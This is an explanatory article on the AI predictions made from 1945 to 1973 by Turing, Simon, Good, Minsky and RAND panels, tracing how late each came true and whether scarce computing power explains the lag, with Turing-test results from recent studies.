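# Early Predictions of Machine Intelligence, What Was Achieved, and the Role of Computing Power

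## What is being compared, and how is computing measured?

Early predictions of machine intelligence are forecasts researchers made between 1945 and 1973, in the first decades of the electronic computer, about when machines would think, learn or outdo people at particular tasks. Many gave dates. Most came true decades late, and some still have no clear outcome.

A well-known example dates from 14 November 1957, when the economist Herbert Simon told a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh that a digital computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. Simon had prepared the address with the computer scientist Allen Newell, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). In May 1997, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the reigning champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 points to 2.5 in a six-game match. The lag, meaning the number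 of years between the predicted date and the actual date, was therefore thirty years, from 1967 to 1997.

Cases like this one raise the questions of how far off the early forecasts were as a group and whether the scarcity and expense of computing explain the delay. In chess, hardware is a plausible explanation. IBM's *Deep Blue*, the company's history of the machine, says that the first complete chess program ran in 1957 on a computer that carried out 42,000 instructions per second, while Deep Blue evaluated 200 million chess positions per second. But forty years of work on chess programs also separate the two machines, and the speed figures alone cannot show whether hardware or programming mattered more.

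### What makes a forecast testable

A forecast is a statement about the future that events could show to be wrong. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) similarly says that a person who believes a prediction should expect to see different outcomes than a person who does not. In practice, a forecast should therefore state a date, a criterion for success and any conditions.

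Simon's chess forecast had all of these: a date ten years off, a criterion (the world championship), and a condition, "unless the rules bar it from competition". The economics blog Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the passage. The condition mattered, because the championship has remained a contest between people and no computer has held the title. People usually score the forecast by when a machine first beat the reigning champion in a match under standard tournament conditions, which is a slightly different criterion from Simon's. In the same address, Simon also said that the range of problems machines could handle would match that of the human mind "in a visible future", but that prediction has no date, so no one can calculate its lag.

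Criteria are much harder to apply when a forecast is about intelligence in general. Human-level AI usually means a machine that can do about the full range of intellectual work that people do, but authors set different thresholds, so observers who agree on everything a machine does can still disagree about whether it is human-level.

Forecasts can also be unconditional or conditional. An unconditional forecast gives a date and is wrong if the event has not happened by then. A conditional forecast has the form "if X happens, then Y will follow", for example "if machines reach this size, they will be able to translate languages". If machines have not reached that size by 1980, the conditional forecast is untested rather than wrong. Some forecasters combined the two. Muehlhauser (2016), in a study of past AI predictions for the funder Open Philanthropy, quotes the British mathematician I. J.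 Good, who reasoned in 1962 that if engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could probably build one with that of a baby at many times the expense. Good then guessed a date of 1978 and a cost of 10^(8.7 ± 1.0) dollars, or about $50 million to $5 billion.

This difference matters for the hardware question. Suppose that two researchers in 1960 correctly estimated how large a computer a task would need. One predicted a date, assuming that such computers would soon be cheap, and the other stated only the size. If the hardware then arrived twenty years late, only the second researcher's prediction was right, even though the two had agreed about intelligence. Armstrong and colleagues recommend identifying such hidden assumptions before judging a prediction, because the real disagreement often lies in them.

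### Units of computing

Compute is the amount of calculation a program uses or a machine can supply. The word can mean a total, such as the arithmetic needed to finish a job, or a rate, such as the arithmetic a machine performs each second.

The standard unit of computation for modern AI is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2025) defines it as a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of floating-point numbers, the format computers use for numbers with a fractional part. Engineers also write "flops" for operations per second, as IBM does when it gives Deep Blue's speed as 11.38 billion flops. At that speed, Deep Blue would perform about 10^15 FLOP in a day.

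Before the 2000s people usually rated computers in MIPS, millions of instructions per second. An instruction is one elementary step of a program, such as fetching a number from memory, comparing two numbers or adding them. Instructions don't convert exactly to FLOP, because some early machines needed many instructions for a single floating-point multiplication, while a modern chip can perform many multiplications with one instruction. Comparisons across the decades are accurate to within roughly a factor of ten, which is normally enough because computing power differs between eras by many powers of ten.

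Memory is a separate limit, because a faster processor does not help a program that is too big to fit. Memory is measured in bits, each a single 0 or 1, and in bytes of eight bits. The IBM 704, which ran the 1957 chess program, had 70 kilobytes of memory, or about 560,000 bits. That is enough for 35,000 numbers of 16 bits each, with no room left for the program.

A machine rated at 1 MIPS carries out 10^6 instructions per second, so a job of 10^14 instructions takes 10^14 / 10^6 = 10^8 seconds. That is a little over three years, at about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds per year. This assumes that the machine runs nothing else and the program has no errors.

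| Speed of machine | Time for 10^14 instructions |
|---|---|
| 0.042 MIPS (IBM 704) | about 75 years |
| 1 MIPS | about 3 years |
| 100 MIPS | about 12 days |
| 10,000 MIPS | just under 3 hours |

An IBM 704 that started this job in 1957 would still be running it in December 2026. The last row matters because a researcher who gets an answer in three hours can correct the program and try again the same afternoon, so a faster machine also speeds up the discovery of better methods.

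### Price and Moore's law

Price-performance, the amount of computing a fixed sum of money buys, is a better measure of what a university laboratory could use than the speed of the best machine in the world. *Trends in AI* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that the price-performance of AI chips has improved by 49% a year since 2023, after inflation. Price-performance barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to a new generation of chips.

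Total compute can grow much faster than price-performance because developers can also spend more. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training leading models rises 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying that by the 1.49-fold yearly growth in price-performance gives 5.2, close to the fivefold yearly growth it reports in the compute used to train leading language models. The figures cover slightly different periods, so they match only roughly, but they indicate that most of the recent growth came from higher spending.

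Over the longer run, machines got cheaper mainly because the number of components on a chip doubled about every two years, a trend known as Moore's law. Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, first described the trend in 1965. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he initially projected a doubling every year, to 65,000 components per chip by 1975, and in 1975 revised this to a doubling every two years. Mollick (2006) notes a third version, common in the business press, in which chip performance doubles every eighteen months.

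The choice of version matters a great deal over long periods. Over the thirty years from 1967 to 1997, doubling every two years gives a factor of about 33,000, doubling every eighteen months gives about a million, and doubling every year gives about a billion. A forecaster who used the wrong version could be badly wrong even if they understood perfectly what the task required.

Moore's law describes the number of components on a chip and does not refer directly to speed or price. It relates to price-performance because, according to the Computer History Museum's *Moore's Law*, doubling the complexity of a chip doubled computing power "without significantly increasing cost". Armstrong and colleagues class the law as a highly successful non-causal model, meaning a trend that people extend into the future without a theory of what drives it. Simon spoke eight years before Moore published the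 law.

### Training and running

Programs that learn use compute in two stages, training and running. In training, a computer processes many examples and repeatedly adjusts the program's internal numbers, called parameters, until its output improves. Running, which specialists often call inference, means using the finished program. Training happens once per model, while running happens each time someone uses it. A program like Deep Blue, whose builders wrote most of its chess knowledge by hand, needs hardly any training, so nearly all of its compute goes into running. Anyone who claims that an old computer was not powerful enough for a task therefore has to specify the stage, since a computer might comfortably run a program that it could never have trained.

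Developers seldom publish the compute they used for training, so outsiders estimate it. One method calculates the number of operations from the model's design and training data. Another multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the time they ran and the share of peak speed they achieved. According to Epoch AI, that share is 30 to 50% for large runs, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. For example, 30,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, running for 45 days at 40% of that peak, perform about 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which presents Epoch AI's database, gives the margins of error: a factor of 3 either way for well-documented models, 10 for less certain ones and about 31 for speculative ones.

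The highest estimate in that database is for GPT-6 Astra, which the American company OpenAI released in September 2026. Our World in Data puts it at about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP. It adds that roughly half of the notable models have no figure, including many of the newest leading ones, so the true record may be higher. Deep Blue, at the speed IBM quotes, would need about 2.6 billion years to do the same amount of arithmetic.

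### What a bottleneck is

An input is the bottleneck if its shortage limits progress, so that more of the other inputs would help little. If compute was the bottleneck in the 1960s, then giving researchers machines a thousand times faster, and nothing else, would have brought the predicted results forward by many years. Otherwise, the faster machines would have helped little, because the programs running on them would still have been inadequate.

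Several other inputs could have been the scarce one:

- ideas, meaning methods that nobody had yet invented
- knowledge, meaning the everyday facts about the world that a program needs and that somebody has to put into it
- data, meaning examples from which a program can learn
- money

In a 1977 interview that Muehlhauser quotes, John McCarthy, a founder of the field, said that machine intelligence would need "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins coming first.

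These inputs depend on one another. Money buys compute, with price-performance determining how much, and also pays for the people who have ideas. A better idea can also replace compute. A method that needs a hundredth of the instructions cuts the three-year job above to twelve days on the same machine. So a task that was out of reach in 1965 may have needed a faster computer or a more efficient method, and often either would have been enough. Nobody can rerun the 1960s with better machines, so the nearest substitutes are to run old programs on new hardware, work out whether new methods would have fitted on old hardware, and look at other kinds of software that needed the same machines.

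### A short chronology

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed judging machine intelligence by conversation, and in 1956 a summer workshop at Dartmouth College gave the field of artificial intelligence its name. Muehlhauser places the peak of the optimism that followed between 1956 and 1973. In 1966 an official report led the US government to cancel its funding for machine translation. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book in 1969 on the limits of simple neural networks, which are learning programs loosely modelled on brain cells, and in 1973 a report by James Lighthill led Britain to cut most of its support for AI research. Interest revived in the early 1980s with expert systems, which applied hand-written rules to narrow commercial problems, and with Japan's ten-year Fifth Generation project to build intelligent computers. It faded again towards the end of the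 decade. Deep Blue won its match in 1997. In 2012 a neural network trained at the University of Toronto on GPUs, chips made for drawing images, won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. AlphaGo, from the London laboratory DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and in 2017 Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind most later language models. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, in September 2024. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic, set a record on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities in November 2026. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reported that on 20 November the mathematician Levent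 Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found by working with Claude. The proof ran to 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, and *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), on the Lean community blog, certified it as correct the next day. That month Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six leading models on tasks from Epoch AI's office, and none met the standard the organisation sets for its employees.

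## What did the first AI researchers predict?

The forecasts begin with Turing, who was writing about machine intelligence by 1948 and made a dated prediction in 1950. In a 2018 essay on the origins of the field, the roboticist Rodney Brooks describes a paper that Turing wrote in 1948 and that went unpublished until 1970. In it, Turing considered a machine that would imitate a whole person, but decided that the sensors and motors of the day might not be good enough. He suggested starting with games and cryptography, and to a lesser extent translation and mathematics.

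### Turing's fifty years

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with a test he called the imitation game. An interrogator exchanges written messages with a machine and a person and has to decide which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questions. He expected the computers to have a storage capacity of about 10^9 binary digits, or 125 megabytes.

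In Turing's forecast, the machine only has to fool the interrogator in 30% of games. People sometimes reverse the odds, as Brooks does when he gives the machine a 70% chance of fooling a person. An interrogator who guessed at random would be right half the time, so a machine could meet Turing's criterion and still be distinguishable from a person. Turing hoped that machines would "eventually compete with men in all purely intellectual fields", but he gave no date for that. His other dated forecast was that by the end of the century people would be able to speak of machines thinking without expecting anyone to contradict them.

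Turing was unusually explicit about hardware. He argued that a digital computer with enough storage and speed and a suitable program can imitate any machine that moves between distinct states, and he estimated each of these requirements. Estimates of the brain's storage ran from 10^10 to 10^15 binary digits. He favoured the low end and believed that only a small fraction was used for the higher kinds of thinking, while most of the rest held visual impressions. He would therefore be surprised if the imitation game needed more than 10^9 digits, at least against a blind person. He put the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at 2 × 10^9. A store of 10^7 was already practicable, so his forecast required storage to grow a hundredfold in fifty years.

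Turing thought that computers probably did not need to be faster. Their counterparts to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than the cells themselves, and he expected this margin to cover any losses of speed. The comparison overstates the computer's advantage, because the brain's cells all work at the same time, while a computer of 1950 carried out its instructions one after another.

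Turing considered programming the main remaining problem. He wrote about a thousand binary digits of program a day and calculated that sixty people working at that rate for fifty years might finish the job if they threw nothing away. That is 60 × 50 × 365 × 1,000, or about 1.1 × 10^9 digits, enough to fill the store. He wanted a faster method and proposed writing a simple program that resembled a child's mind, then teaching it. He had taught one small "child machine" a few things, but did not consider the experiment a real success.

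Turing presented all of this as conjecture. He admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments, and wrote that the only satisfactory support would be to wait until the end of the century and do the experiment.

### The Dartmouth proposal of 1955

McCarthy, Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories wrote the proposal for the Dartmouth workshop. Armstrong and colleagues classify it as a plan rather than a dated forecast in *AI prediction case study 1*, which reprints its opening paragraph. The organisers conjectured that people could describe "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They wanted to find out how machines could use language, form abstractions, solve problems reserved for humans and improve themselves.

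The organisers thought that ten people working for two months in the summer could make a significant advance on one or more of these problems. They conceded that existing computers might be too slow and too small to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but, as Brooks quotes them, they saw the inability to write good enough programs as the major obstacle.

### Simon and Newell's four predictions

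In November 1957, Simon and Newell made four forecasts for the next ten years, including the one about chess. They also predicted that a digital computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem", that one would write music "accepted by critics as possessing considerable aesthetic value", and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements about them.

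Some reprints cut the psychology prediction short. The text on Conversable Economist ends at "qualitative statements", which would make the prediction almost trivial, since psychologists already wrote their theories that way. A book chapter on Simon by Gigerenzer and Goldstein gives the full wording, "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs". The prediction was therefore that psychologists would come to explain the mind by describing programs. Simon meant this literally, and regarded a program that simulated human thought as a psychological theory.

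The result of a chess championship can settle the prediction about chess, but the other three predictions depend on people's judgement. Mathematicians have to decide whether a theorem is important, critics have to agree on the value of the music, and someone has to count psychological theories.

Simon and Newell based their confidence on existing programs, though Simon warned the audience that there were still very few. Oliver Selfridge and G. P. Dinneen had written a program that learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, and Newell, J. C. Shaw and Simon had written one that discovered proofs of theorems in logic. One computer designed small electric motors for a manufacturer, from the customer's specifications to the final design. Another played a fair game of checkers, and several could play chess at a basic level. The ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois composed music in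 an old contrapuntal style, and a judge whom Simon trusted found the result aesthetically interesting. The predictions about chess, theorems and music all extended what programs had already begun to do.

They gave no figure for the speed or memory their predictions required. But Simon said that intuition, insight and learning no longer belonged only to humans, because "any large high-speed computer can be programmed to exhibit them". This suggests he thought the large machines of 1957 were already powerful enough, at least to show these abilities in some form.

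The predictions drew immediate criticism from Richard Bellman, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, a Californian research institute where Newell also worked. In *Letter to the Editor—On "Heuristic Problem Solving," by Simon and Newell* (1958), sent to the journal that had published the talk, Bellman offered people making predictions a "Principle of Optimism": "Never make negative predictions". Simon and Newell answered in the same issue. Their *Letter to the Editor—Reply* (1958) summarised Bellman as calling the predictions incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist, and addressed each charge in turn.

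### "Any work that a man can do"

Simon's most quoted forecast was that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser traced the sentence to its source and dates it to 1960, so the deadline was 1980. Many writers date it to 1965, which would make the deadline 1985.

In the surrounding passage, which is about jobs, Simon expected people and machines to divide work according to comparative advantage, the economic principle that each party should do the work at which it is relatively best. For example, a machine might do ten times as much bookkeeping per hour as a person and twice as much digging. Although it is better at both, as long as such machines are scarce, their owners gain most by using them for bookkeeping and leaving the digging to people. Simon thought people would keep their greatest advantage in work that required flexible handling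 of rough surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, and in some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face service.

Muehlhauser concludes that it is unclear whether Simon was forecasting human-level AI. The context rules out the popular reading that Simon expected people to have no work left by 1980. But Simon made the technological claim without exceptions, and people can have a comparative advantage in some work even if machines are better at all of it, as the digging example shows. His claim is therefore still a bold forecast of what machines would be able to do. The passage gives no estimate of the computers this would require.

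### Good's dates and costs

I. J. Good made a series of predictions between 1959 and 1970, including his 1962 guess of 1978, and Muehlhauser quotes each of them. In a 1959 report, Good estimated that "a really useful artificial brain" would take twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which is about 13 to 30 years, or 1972 to 1989. The estimate applied only if somebody built the brain within the next hundred years, which he thought more likely than not. He thought a good enough machine, costing perhaps $100 million, could design a better one. He expected an "explosion" to follow, in which machines would take over all the problems of science and technology and people would no longer need to work.

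In 1965 Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", and thought it more probable than not that somebody would build one in the twentieth century. By 1970 his estimate was about 1994, plus or minus ten years. The 1959 report had given a central estimate of 1979, so the expected date had moved fifteen years later in eleven years. The 1959 estimate was for a useful brain, which is defined differently, but Good expected that machine to set off an intelligence explosion, so the comparison is reasonably fair.

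Good also raised his cost estimate to about $500 million, the middle of his 1962 range and five times the 1959 figure. He based the estimate on his lizard argument, in which the main difficulty lay at the bottom of the scale, and whoever had matched an ordinary baby could reach "the baby Newton" for a small percentage more. Good therefore treated the step from lizard to human mainly as a matter of expense, and he was one of the few forecasters of the period to estimate its cost.

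### Minsky and the quotation in *Life*

Marvin Minsky's published forecasts were looser. In 1961, aged 33, he wrote, "Within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence." The word "may" makes this impossible to refute, and a lifetime is a long deadline (Minsky died in 2016). In 1967 he was firmer, saying he was convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and that researchers would have "substantially solved" the problem of creating artificial intelligence. If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the deadline fell between 1992 and 1997. He did not mention the size or cost of the machines in either passage.

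In 1970, *Life* magazine published a much more extreme forecast, attributed to Minsky, in an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a mobile robot at Stanford. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that in three to eight years there would be a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being", able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. The machine would begin to educate itself and reach genius level a few months later. Darrach added that other researchers found this timetable somewhat wishful and commonly said they would need fifteen years.

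Minsky denied saying it. He wrote a rebuttal soon after the article appeared, according to histories of the field by Pamela McCorduck and Daniel Crevier that Muehlhauser cites. In an interview published in 1997, he called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach at Stanford, told McCorduck that many of the direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Raphael also said that Darrach described seeing the robot hurry from office to office, but that the laboratory was changing computers during the visit and never demonstrated anything. Darrach misspelled the robot's name throughout and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

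The article's errors and Raphael's account make it a poor source, so the quotation should not count as one of Minsky's forecasts. A denial from Minsky alone would not be enough to reject it. Minsky later said that at the time he had shared McCarthy's view that an intelligent system would take from four to four hundred years. The earliest evidence Muehlhauser found of Minsky endorsing that range is from 1981, so it is uncertain what Minsky expected in 1970.

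The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in a 1988 book that McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade. This claim calls for similar caution because Moravec published it 25 years after the founding.

### Licklider's caution

Some widely read work of the period was more careful. In the 1960 paper *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist and computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider proposed a close partnership in which people would set goals, form hypotheses and judge results, while computers did the routine work in between. Licklider cited a study group on the Air Force's research problems, which had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking or problem solving of military significance before 1980. This left about five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, but he added, in the passage Muehlhauser quotes, "The 15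 may be 10 or 500".

The Air Force group's date was the same as Simon's deadline, but its criterion was narrower. Licklider differed mainly because he admitted how uncertain the date was and proposed a use for computers that would be worthwhile even if the date was wrong by centuries. He did not tie the estimate to a machine of any particular size.

| Forecast | What was to happen | When it fell due | Hardware figure |
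|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | interrogator right at most 70% of the time after five minutes | about 2000 | 10^9 binary digits of storage, no extra speed |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | chess champion, new theorem, valued music, psychology as programs | 1967 | none |
| Good, 1959 | useful artificial brain | 1972 to 1989 | about $100 million |
| Simon, 1960 | any work a person can do | 1980 | none |
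| Air Force group, cited by Licklider, 1960 | much military thinking by machines alone | not before 1980 | none |
| Minsky, 1961 | machines may surpass people in general intelligence | "our lifetime" | none |
| Good, 1962 | machine that sets off an explosion in science | 1978 | about $50 million to $5 billion |
| Good, 1965 | ultraintelligent machine, more probable than not | by 2000 | none |
| Minsky, 1967 | artificial intelligence substantially solved | about 1992 to 1997 | none |
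| Good, 1970 | ultraintelligent machine | 1984 to 2004 | none |

### What larger groups expected

These were the opinions of a few prominent people, but three studies asked larger groups. Two of them used the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire without meeting, receive a summary of everyone's answers with the reasons for unusual ones, and then answer again. After several rounds, the organisers report the median answer and the quartiles, which enclose the middle half of the answers.

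*Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) describes a large Delphi exercise at RAND on science, population, automation, space, war and weapons. The organisers approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Just over half were RAND staff or consultants. Each of the six panels had four rounds about two months apart, and an average of 14.5 people per panel answered each round. The organisers usually asked for the year by which an event had an even chance of having happened.

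The forecast closest to human-level AI came from the automation panel. The panel's median date for a machine that "comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150" was 1990, with quartiles of 1984 and 2000. The machine would count as comprehending a test if it could answer questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams. The 1990 date meant an even chance of such a machine by then, which is weaker than a firm prediction. Where Gordon and Helmer asked for both figures, the date respondents gave for 90% confidence was typically 1.8 times as far away as their even-chance date. If that ratio held here, the panel's date for 90% confidence would have been about 2011.

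The IQ question replaced one from an earlier round, which asked when computing machines would become the most significant intelligence on earth. The upper quartile of the answers was "never". When the organisers asked about the IQ test instead, the median was 1995 and the quartiles were 1985 and 2025. After they added the explanation of "comprehends", the median moved to 1990 and the range narrowed to sixteen years. Feedback between rounds may have caused some of this convergence, but much of the original disagreement was probably about what the question meant. The science panel was also asked when machines would become the most significant source of intelligence on earth, and did not expect this for decades, if ever. Experts in 1964 could therefore expect a machine to score 150 on an IQ test by 1990 without expecting it to rival humanity.

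The automation panel also estimated that managers would widely use automatic decision-making for industrial and national planning by 1979, with quartiles of 1977 and 1997. Gordon and Helmer's composite picture of 1984 included translating machines, sophisticated teaching machines in general use, and automated libraries that looked up and copied material. Their picture of 2000 added "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" and robots for menial services. Bauman's short RAND retrospective, *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (2020), counts automated translation among the successes.

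The organisers asked when these products would arrive, but not what computers they would need. In the opening round, respondents had suggested two hardware developments, pocket-sized personal computers and electronics miniaturised to the molecular level, but neither is in the final results. Gordon and Helmer warned readers not to trust any of the dates too much, because the panels were small, their members' expertise varied, and unforeseeable breakthroughs might occur.

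For the next survey, in 1972, the British researcher Donald Michie turned to people closer to the subject. He asked 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near machine intelligence when computing systems would show intelligence at the adult human level. According to Muehlhauser, 27% expected this within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50 years (the figures add up to 101 because of rounding). The median answer was between 1992 and 2022. Michie does not seem to have asked the respondents how confident they were, and his question did not specify the hardware.

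These answers are much more cautious than the famous quotations. Fewer than a third of the respondents gave a timetable like Simon's from 1960, and the largest group put human-level machines beyond 2022. However, the survey came after several setbacks, including the end of American funding for machine translation. Muehlhauser found no earlier survey of this question, so it is unclear whether most researchers had always been more cautious than Simon and Minsky or had become so by 1972.

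Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973), in *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, took a more practical approach. They began by stating that machine intelligence was still far less complex than human thought. Then they divided the field into areas and imagined products that progress in each area might lead to. In a Delphi study, AI experts estimated when each product would exist as a prototype and when it would be sold commercially. The experts also judged how possible and how desirable the applications were. It is easier to check whether a product is on sale than whether a machine has reached human level, and separate dates allow for the years between a laboratory demonstration and a commercial product.

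### Why the optimism seemed reasonable

The early programs appeared within a few years of the first computers and did things that people associated with education and talent. In *AI prediction case study 1*, Armstrong and colleagues reconstruct how this would have looked to the Dartmouth organisers. The organisers had a long record of building simple models of complicated problems and then improving them, and intelligence looked like another problem of this kind. Logic and information theory had also advanced quickly. Computers already did mathematical work that once only highly skilled people could do, so there was no particular reason to think understanding an English sentence would be much harder.

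This reasoning was based on the assumption that the harder a task is for people, the harder it is for machines. Researchers later recognised that the reverse is often true, a pattern called Moravec's paradox. Formal reasoning can take little computation, while seeing and moving take an enormous amount.

Chess mattered because many researchers believed that it contained the essence of thought. In a 1983 book that Muehlhauser quotes, McCorduck and Edward Feigenbaum, one of the field's pioneers, recalled that the first generation expected chess to reveal general principles that would apply to every other activity requiring intelligence. On this view, progress in chess was also progress towards human-level AI, so forecasts about the world championship were relevant to intelligence in general. They observed that nobody seems to have considered the many brilliant chess players who are otherwise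 unexceptional, or the brilliant people who play chess badly. Turing had been less sure about chess. He noted that many people favoured it as a starting point, but thought that researchers should also try giving a machine good sense organs and teaching it English.

The equipment of the time made chess and similar problems easier to work on than vision. Brooks describes how a researcher in the early 1960s got a picture into a computer by photographing the scene on film, printing the photograph, and fixing the print to a drum that turned beside a single light sensor. Moves in a game, formulas and typed sentences needed only a keyboard and a printer. In 1963 Larry Roberts, a doctoral student at MIT, wrote a program that found the edges of wooden blocks in a carefully lit scene. After that, many researchers gave their programs a description of the blocks instead of an image, reasoning that somebody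 could in principle solve the problem of vision. Much of the early success came from problems that left out the parts of intelligence that later proved hardest.

Turing pointed out in 1950 that storage for even a thousand digits had been very rare until fairly recently, but storage for ten million was now feasible. He thought people doubted machines partly because they had only seen ones with very little storage, and that a machine with more would behave in more varied ways.

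There were also reasons for doubt, some of them available at the time. Philosophers had long pointed out how complicated the mind is, and the early successes might have been on the easy problems. Armstrong and colleagues also compare the brain with the IBM 701, a computer designed by Rochester with 73,728 bits of memory. Turing's estimate of the memory needed for the imitation game was about 14,000 times as large, and his lowest estimate for the whole brain was about 136,000 times as large. Anyone who expected intelligence from machines close to the 701's size had to assume that most of the brain's processing was unnecessary for thought. Armstrong and colleagues write that this assumption was not obviously right or wrong in 1955.

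## How did those predictions turn out?

By December 2026, machines had done most of the specific things early forecasters predicted, usually decades later than forecast. The broader predictions about general intelligence either have not come true or are still disputed.

Many of the forecasts had loose criteria, so people often disagree about when they came true. The table therefore gives the earliest date when someone could reasonably claim that a forecast had come true, and the date after which that is hard to deny. The RAND dates are the panel's medians. The last row comes from a later list by Claude Shannon.

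| Forecast | Due | Earliest defensible date | Beyond dispute | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950: interrogator right at most 70% of the time | about 2000 | 2014 | 2025 | 14 to 25 |
| Turing, 1950: computer with 10^9 bits of storage | about 2000 | 1985 | 2000 | none |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: chess champion | 1967 | 1997 | 1997 | 30 |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: important new theorem | 1967 | 1996 | 2026 | 29 to 59 |
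| Simon and Newell, 1957: music of aesthetic value | 1967 | by 1967 | no agreed date | none, on Simon's reading |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: psychology as programs | 1967 | not met | not met | – |
| Good, 1959: useful artificial brain | about 1979 | 2022 | no agreed date | at least 43 |
| Air Force group, 1960: little military thinking by machines alone before 1980 | 1980 | held | held | none |
| Simon, 1960: any work a person can do | 1980 | not met | not met | 46 so far |
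| RAND panel, 1964: translation with correct grammar | 1979 or earlier | 1977 | 2020 | none to 41 or more |
| RAND panel, 1964: IQ score above 150 | 1990 | 2023 | no agreed date | at least 33 |
| Good, 1965: ultraintelligent machine | 2000 | not met | not met | 26 so far |
| Minsky, 1967: artificial intelligence substantially solved | 1992 to 1997 | arguable in 2026 | not met | at least 29 |
| Shannon, 1984: proof of the Riemann hypothesis | 2001 | 2026 | 2026 | 25 |

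### Turing's five-minute game

*Who are you?* (2026), a study of models that imitate particular people, points out that Turing's figures of five minutes and 70% belong to a prediction about machines around the year 2000, which is separate from the Turing test itself. People often treat these figures as the test's pass mark. Many researchers now apply a stricter standard, under which interrogators must do no better than chance.

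The earliest claim dates from June 2014, when a chatbot called Eugene Goostman convinced 33% of the judges at an event at the Royal Society in London that it was human. Taken literally, that meets Turing's figure, but there were only 30 judges, and the program posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which excused its poor English and its ignorance. Large language models, which learn to write from enormous collections of text, later did better. *Who are you?* describes an online game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a bot. Players facing a bot identified it correctly in 60% of games, though they had less than half the time Turing allowed.

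Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, kept the five-minute limit and the three-party game. Each interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a program at the same time, then chose which was the person. The 284 participants, who were undergraduates and paid online volunteers, played 1,023 games. Jones and Bergen registered their plan in advance. In some conditions, they told the language model to play a shy young person who used slang and knew internet culture.

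| Program | Interrogator chose it as the human | Interrogator was right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 27% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 44% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 64% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 77% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | 79% |

GPT-4.5 met Turing's forecast even without the persona, although interrogators still told it from a person more than half the time. With the persona, they picked it as the human more often than they picked the real person.

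ELIZA's score suggests that Turing's mark was not very demanding. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote the original program at MIT in the mid-1960s. It picks out keywords and mostly turns the user's statements into questions, yet it came within seven percentage points of the mark. Some interrogators probably expected a modern AI to be fluent and helpful, and mistook ELIZA's evasive replies for an uncooperative person's. Part of the 25-year lag may therefore be due to how rarely anyone ran the experiment on a large scale.

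Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, followed Turing's instructions as closely as they could and got a very different result, with only one participant misidentifying GPT-4. Participants needed more than five minutes to decide, so Temtsin and colleagues suspect that short time limits explain the positive results elsewhere. This is a reasonable objection to the claim that machines can pass for human in general, but a weaker one to Turing's forecast, because he set the five-minute limit himself. Neuroscience News' *Advanced AI Passes the Turing Test for the First Time* reports that the version of Jones and Bergen's study published in 2026 included fifteen-minute conversations.

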